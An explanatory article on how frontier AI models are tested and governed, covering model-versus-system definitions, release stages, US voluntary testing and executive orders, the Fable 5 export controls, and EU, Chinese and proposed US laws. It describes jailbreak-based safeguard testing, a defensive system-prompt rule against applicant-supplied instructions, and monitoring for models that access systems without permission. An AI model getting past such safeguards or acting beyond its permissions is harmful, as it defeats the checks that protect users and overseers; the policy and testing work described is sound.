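# Mandatory and voluntary testing of AI models, and the case for governing AI in use as well as at release

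## From trained model to working system

In pre-release testing, testers examine an advanced AI model before its developer makes it available outside the company. They look for dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping somebody make a biological weapon, and try to break through the protections against misuse of those abilities. Developers do much of this work themselves, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do some of it. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

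The models at issue are "frontier" models, which are general-purpose and at or near the limit of what current AI can do. People rarely use one directly. They use a product built around it, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a company's customer-service line. Often someone other than the model's developer makes that product. Much of the disagreement about testing concerns the difference between the model and the products built from it.

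### Model, system, configuration

A model is the trained network itself. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, turn this into a test that a regulator could apply. Something belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, if training set its values, and if those values normally stay fixed afterwards. The weights meet all three conditions. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, does not, because it is text that training did not set. A database that the system searches for relevant documents also fails the test, as does the "temperature" setting, which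 controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Components that are themselves trained are harder to classify. A filter that screens inputs may itself be a small neural network with its own trained weights. A firm can also adapt a model cheaply by training a small add-on and attaching it to the original, and Sun and colleagues accept that such an add-on could arguably count as a core component.

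A system is a model together with everything built around it so that people can use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. EU law makes the same distinction. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

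Other legislators have been less careful to distinguish models from systems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", and the rest of the definition closely tracks the definition of a system used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA). Anyone who reads a statute or a press release on AI testing therefore has to check whether "model" means the trained model or the whole system.

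The line between a model and the system built around it can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

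An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A language model by itself only turns an input into an output, usually text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its task, splits up the work and handles the outputs. If the model outputs a request to search a database, for example, the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. As Sun and colleagues point out, the capacity to act therefore lies in the system, not in the model. European Commission guidance accordingly treats agents as AI systems, since an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface.

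A configuration is the combination of model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, scaffold and safeguards that makes up a particular system. Firms that buy the same model will rarely run the same configuration, and the differences can considerably change what the system does.

### The stages of a model's life

Training has two stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond in useful or appropriate ways. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

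Testing inside the company starts at this stage, well before launch. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and the developer may keep training the model after the test.

Then the developer's own staff start to use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, which means making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This stage can last for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which collects the few publicly known cases of internal deployment.

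The staff's version may differ a lot from the one that customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permissions that no customer would receive, such as access to the company's code or the ability to launch training runs. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt. Because no customer depends on a stable version, the company can also keep changing the system without reaching a natural point to stop and check it. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found no public evidence on what internal systems could access, so it is hard to know how common the widest permissions are.

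Release is the moment a developer makes a model available outside the company. A limited release goes to selected partners, such as a few large customers or a group of security researchers. A general release goes to everyone, and the model can be hosted or open-weight. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer can monitor traffic, tighten a filter or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights.

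Other firms then deploy the model, sometimes within hours and sometimes after a year. A bank, hospital or software company writes a system prompt, connects its own tools and puts the resulting system to use. The model's developer may know little about that system.

Developers keep updating the model. They gather feedback, train it further on new material and connect it to databases of recent facts, so they don't have to repeat pre-training. Updates range from trivial changes to what amounts to a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, but large developers set out in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

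The last stage is retirement. The developer of a hosted model retires it by switching it off, and every product that relied on it has to move to another model. Nobody can retire an open-weight model this way, because the copies people have downloaded keep working.

Few models go through these stages strictly in order. A company may be using a successor internally while it updates the current model and retires an older one.

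### What "pre-deployment testing" means

Deployment here means putting a model to use in a particular setting, whether by its developer or by another organisation. A developer releases each version once, apart from any widening of access, but each organisation with a use for the model deploys it separately.

Official usage often treats deployment and release as the same thing. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The term doesn't cover giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can evaluate it, or use by the developer's own staff, which the law covers in separate provisions. The EU separates the ideas more clearly. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page distinguish "placing on the market", the first time anyone makes a model or system available in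 the EU, from "putting into service", the supply of a system for its first use, including the supplier's own use.

The phrase "pre-deployment testing" is likely to mislead. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), the US standards agency NIST promised "pre-deployment evaluations" and described them as evaluation of models "before they are publicly available". Testing a model before release doesn't guarantee that anyone will test what a hospital later builds with it, although the hospital's project is also a deployment in the ordinary sense of the word.

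### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, illustrates the methods. In chemistry and in biology, the Institute's staff asked each model more than 280 open-ended questions and compared its score with that of people with PhDs, who averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In cybersecurity, they run an agent on a computer network that simulates a real target and record which steps of a multi-stage attack it completes. They also study how much a model helps people. People without a scientific background who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet.

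Refusals interfere with such tests. If a model declines to answer a question about toxins, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's announcement. Even then, a score is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on the model's ability, because a better scaffold might have got more out of the same model. The UK Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

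A safeguard test measures how many hours of work it takes to get past a system's protections. Testers search for a jailbreak, an input that makes the system comply with requests its developer meant it to refuse. The most useful kind to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. With one system, the UK Institute's testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. With another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The Institute has got past the protections of every system it has tested. Its figures measure only whether the model complied, so the answer may still have been wrong or of no use to a novice.

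Some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusal training, which changes its weights. Others, such as filters that screen conversations, run separately on the developer's servers. A safeguard test of a hosted product is therefore already a test of the whole system, not just the model, and its result applies to that system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters and cheaply train away its refusals. A capability score that is tolerable in a well-guarded hosted product may therefore be alarming in an open-weight model.

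### An insurer's agent

Suppose that an insurer, invented for this purpose, sells home insurance and builds an agent on a frontier model. The agent reads applications, looks up records and issues policies. The insurer rents the model through an API, so it never holds the weights. Its configuration looks like this:

- Model version: one dated version of the developer's model, which the insurer's software names in every call.
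- System prompt: three pages of instructions on which homes the company insures, how to price them and when to pass a case to a human underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to accept. One line tells the model to treat whatever applicants write as information and never as instructions.
- Tools: three. One opens an application and its attachments. One searches the company's customer records and a shared database of past claims. One issues a policy, which binds the company and sends the documents to the customer.
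- Permissions: the agent may read any application in the queue and any record that the search returns. It may issue a policy worth up to $500,000 without asking anyone. It cannot change or cancel an existing policy, and it cannot make payments.
- Scaffold: software that hands the model one application at a time, runs the tool calls and stops after forty steps.
- Safeguards: the refusal training in the weights, the developer's filters on inputs and outputs, a log of every tool call, and referral to the human underwriter for any case above the limit or outside the rules.

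An ordinary case takes a minute or two. An application comes in to insure a small house. The scaffold sends the system prompt and the application to the model, and the model's first output is a request to search past claims. The scaffold runs the search, which turns up two water leaks. The model's next output sets a price under the company's rules and requests a policy. The scaffold issues the policy, and nobody at the insurer has read the application.

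Suppose the developer released this model in March and the insurer switched the agent on in October. Anyone who tested the model before release could have examined the model version, its refusal training and the developer's filters, but not the prompt, tools, permissions or scaffold, because those did not exist yet.

Governments and developers disagree about two questions that bear on such an agent. The first is whether the law should require developers to submit their models to outside testing before release or leave such testing voluntary. The second is which stages oversight should cover. It could be limited to a release gate, a check that a model must pass, or is expected to pass, before release. It could also cover the developer's internal use of the model before release and the insurer's use of the agent afterward. Oversight in use would mean monitoring, reporting, auditing and powers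 to intervene while the agent is issuing policies.

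## Voluntary testing before release

No US federal law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. Developers allow it under voluntary arrangements that date back to 2023.

In 2023 President Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 leading AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In October 2023 Biden also signed an executive order that required AI companies to share their safety test results with the government, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). A company had to disclose even alarming results, but the order didn't require it to get permission to release the model. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

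Government testing continued under President Trump because it rested on agreements with individual companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Commerce Department, announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The department kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit covers national security risks and the assessment of both American and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that standards would no longer limit companies after the change. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

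### CAISI's agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five.

An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with weakened safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Staff can run tests in classified environments, which matters for subjects like weapons design, where a good test question may be secret. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced the total without listing the models or their scores.

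The agreements also provide for "post-deployment assessment", so CAISI can assess a model again after an update or after somebody finds a new jailbreak. NIST's announcement gives no schedule for these assessments and no figure for how many of the 40 evaluations took place after release.

No law requires a company to sign a testing agreement. If a company signs and its model gets a bad result, CAISI tells the company, which decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support.

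### The order of June 2, 2026

Worry about hacking led to the next step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners but withheld it from the public. The company had found that the model could discover severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. The partners were to repair their own systems before similar models became widely available.

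An executive order that officials drafted in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed on June 2 limits the period to 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported.

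The testing provisions in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The officials also had to set a threshold on these tests. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. CAISI has no named role, although the Commerce Department takes part in consultations through the director of NIST. The designation depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was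 poor at hacking. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, extend to national security risks in general.

The voluntary framework would work roughly as follows. A developer with a model in training asks the government whether the model is covered, since the threshold is secret and the developer can't otherwise be sure. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The two then choose together which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

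Press reports often describe the 30 days as falling before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to twenty banks on September 1 and to everyone on December 1. Under the order's wording, government access can begin on August 2, before the banks get the model. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, government access could begin as late as November 1, two months after the banks got the model, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, would never have come up for review. The word "other" also suggests that the order's drafters counted the government itself as a trusted partner, the first to get access.

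Thirty days is the maximum access period, so a developer that offered access for a week would still be within the framework. The order sets no pass mark for release. A model with a high score on the benchmark is "covered", and its developer is then invited to share it. Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

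### Export controls on Fable 5

Ten days later the administration restricted two models without using the order at all.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched that week. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the widely available one, and its safeguards passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. If the insurer in the earlier example had built its underwriting agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working, although nobody had complained about it.

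The two sides disagree about the reason for the directive. Anthropic said that the directive gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release. Each account comes from a party to the dispute, and neither is enough to settle how serious the flaw was.

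The clause against licensing was no obstacle because it only stops officials from treating section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. Under section 5, agencies keep the powers other laws give them, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The government can therefore use another law to block a developer's model, whether or not the developer takes part in the voluntary review.

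Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that it should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The August framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

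CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September. Outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework's text.

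Public information about the framework's use comes from people who chose to talk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". An unnamed senior official told the news site Politico later that month that reviewing models before American companies shared them with partners had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, review has become routine. The remark doesn't show how long the reviews take, whether the NSA has designated any model as covered, or whether a developer has ever changed a model as a result.

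### The UK institute's access

The official was explaining a request that had alarmed the British government. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, routinely tests models before their public release and, like CAISI, does so with the developers' consent. Most of the models it wants to test are American.

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until a US review. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, which carried Reuters' account, attributes Politico's report to a senior official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that its stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before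 the companies shared the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Mythos 5.1, saying that it was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. It is less clear that Anthropic was acting on the request, since a model restricted to US organisations would not have gone to a British tester anyway. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned both facts in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide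 capability jumps", which is a smaller claim than testing every important model.

The administration soon dropped the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that, when asked how durable this was, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how long any outcome would last.

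His answer fairly describes the institute's position. A developer faces no penalty in Britain for refusing the institute access or for having a model that does badly in its tests. The institute can tell the developer what it found and publish general results. It has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule requiring unbroken safeguards would have blocked every release.

These episodes suggest that review in the United States has moved towards approval, though perhaps not very far. The export controls applied to models that were already out. The request about Britain concerned who could see a model first, and it ended less than three weeks after it became public. None of the reporting on the August framework describes officials using it to refuse or delay a release.

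That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework is secret. If officials raised a concern in private and a company delayed its launch by a month, the public would probably see only a late launch. Companies also have reasons to feel obliged to accept the invitation. In March the Pentagon deemed Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and in June Anthropic lost two products in an afternoon. A rival deciding whether to skip a voluntary review would presumably consider this, though whether any company has done so is a guess.

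### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which reports of the signing called xAI and the White House lists as SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive was at the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft does have an agreement with CAISI, whereas Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had one in May.

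The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems unintentionally.
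- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

CAISI's testers try to find out what a model can do, while an auditor under the Accord assesses whether the company would notice and respond if a model did something it shouldn't. For example, an auditor might check whether the monitoring software raises an alarm when a model tries to log in to a computer it has no permission to use, and whether anybody acts on the alarm. The Accord also applies after release, since the controls have to run during deployment.

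Crowell & Moring read the Accord as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order, and Trump called it "self-policing". That seems right about who does the checking, because government testers have no part in the four layers. But the Accord is wider in scope than the order, which covers only cyber ability and only the weeks before a model goes to partners.

Under the Accord, each company finds its own auditor. The government does not appoint a common one, and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, but Crowell & Moring thinks even those meetings carry some legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

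On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from the White House's statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also made a softer promise that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

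The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the first auditors may start work without firm standards to audit against. If the auditors helped to write the standards, they would be judging controls against their own rules.

Nobody can enforce any of this in court. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that misses a date has broken a public promise to the president, which may hurt its standing in Washington, but it owes no fine. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, it reports to the board committee, which is responsible for having the problem fixed. The Accord's four layers don't require the company to tell the government or the public, or to hold back a model in the meantime. The task force announced on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but Reuters' report in The Business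 Times mentions no law requiring this. The Accord's signatories accepted only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

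## Mandatory testing and approval

Nobody can enforce the Accord, and many legislators want compulsory testing instead. At least four obligations go by that name, and a government can impose any of them without the rest:

- Duty to test: the developer has to run tests on its own model, but it may keep the results to itself.
- Duty to admit an outside tester: the developer has to let a government body, or a firm that the government accepts, examine the model.
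- Duty to disclose: the developer has to give results to a regulator, to the public or to both.
- Power to delay or block: officials can stop a release, or stop people using a model that is already out.

In June 2026 the US government forced Fable 5 offline, although no federal law required Anthropic to test the model, show it to anyone or report on it. California's SB 53 does nearly the reverse. It requires large developers to publish their method for assessing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model, but it does not let officials block a release.

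The power to block a release comes in two forms. An approval rule makes release unlawful until an official agrees, while a stop-order rule makes it lawful until an official objects. If the responsible office is short of staff and falls three months behind, every developer in the queue waits three months under an approval rule. Under a stop-order rule, three months' worth of models are released unexamined.

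### The European Union

The EU AI Act combines a duty to test, a duty to disclose and a stop-order power. It contains no approval rule for models.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

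Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, but sets no pass mark. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the developer must document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission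 that supervises such models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer that sends an interim version has up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

The Code also commits signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip this step if it can show that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter quite a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks.

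Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta has the same legal duties under Article 55 as the others, but it has to prove in another way that it meets them.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer has to give access. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

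The EU usually exercises its power after a model is released. A developer can send its report on launch day, and thousands of customers may be using the model before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. If officials then find something alarming in a hosted model, they can have it withdrawn. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would be too late because people could already have downloaded copies.

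### China

China's rules come much closer to a licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret that condition broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots.

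The provider first assesses the service or hires a firm to do so, then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office runs its own tests and passes the case to the national office, which makes the final decision. The process is officially called "filing", but a provider can't lawfully launch without completing it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had cleared 302 services.

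Unlike the American order and the EU Act, the Chinese process has numerical pass marks. They are set out in a 2024 document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, which later became the basis of a national standard. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them for the test, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

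The 31 risks are mostly kinds of forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. None of them covers a model's ability to hack or to design a pathogen, which the British and American institutes spend most of their effort on. A model could therefore pass in China and still alarm CAISI, or fail in China without alarming CAISI.

The Chinese check also applies to a public service, which is a system, whereas the EU's duties apply to the model. A company that builds an app on an already filed model generally needs only a lighter local registration. The Measures do not cover research or purely internal use. In China, the insurer from the earlier example could run its underwriting agent internally without a filing, but it might need one, or at least a registration, for a chatbot that answered customers' questions.

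### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The proposals it is now considering began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026.

Under the draft, the federal government would have governed the development of AI models, and the states would have kept control over deployment and use. For three years after enactment, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulated AI model development. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the effects on particular laws. A California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would have lapsed, as would part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. California's SB 53 and the frontier safety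 laws of New York and Illinois would have become national standards, which state attorneys general could have helped enforce. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on civil rights, privacy and product liability.

The insurer example shows why this boundary is hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids home insurers to let an AI system set prices by neighbourhood. The insurer can comply by changing its system prompt and checking the agent's prices, so the rule governs use and the draft would have allowed it. If the state also required that any model sold to insurers be trained to ignore postcodes, that rule would govern development, and the draft would probably have blocked it, although both rules have the same purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes the same point about chatbot laws. Many state laws don't clearly separate development from use, and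 courts would have had to decide which rules the draft blocked.

The draft relied on private firms for testing. Large developers would have had to hire an "independent verification organisation" within a year, and every six months after that, to check whether they obeyed the rules and whether their precautions were adequate. CAISI would have licensed these organisations, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year, up from its current $15 million. Testing by the government would have stayed voluntary.

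The limits on state law drew the most criticism, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against them. The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills, and eleven of these, containing most of the package, cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

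### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a set of duties that grow with the size of the developer. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives three tiers for the July version:

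- A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model when it deploys it, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A large frontier developer also has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past three years. It has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for an independent audit every year.
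- A very large frontier developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It has to retain a licensed verification organisation, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

"Catastrophic risk" here means the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only cases where the model does so by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

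The verification organisation does a different job from the yearly auditor. If a developer's framework promises a biology test once a year, the auditor checks that the test took place, while the verification organisation has to judge whether one test a year is enough for a model that the developer updates every few weeks. It must decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private firm would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of mass death. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an organisation loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

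Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to pass the bill but has found two gaps in it. First, a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a start-up with no product could spend $12 billion on training and still have only the lightest duties. Second, officials may raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computation might no longer be covered by the law.

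Outside checks on the largest developers would thus be compulsory, but nobody would have to approve a model before its release. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue a stop order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

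In the July version this would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might have changed the Fable 5 affair, because officials who wanted the model offline on those grounds would have had to put the danger in writing and defend it. Anthropic complained that they had done neither. But the clause covers only those grounds, so an export order on ordinary national security grounds might still have been possible.

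Trahan has since reworked the bill. She published a summary of the new version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to her release, carried by Targeted News Service. The largest change concerns the states. The July version would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under the new version, state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force. A state could demand incident reports within 24 hours even if the federal deadline were longer, but a weaker state deadline would no longer apply.

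*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico for two additions that would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident and subject them to disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Obernolte has not signed on to these changes. Formally, H.R. 9925 is still the July bill, which went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Whether FRONTIER would override state safety laws depends on the version, so a reader needs to know which one a writer meant.

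### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release (Targeted News Service). Of the American bills, only this one has a true approval rule. Developers of advanced AI models would need permission from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a full-on licensing regime". Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, as in FRONTIER, and the government would decide whether to approve them. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

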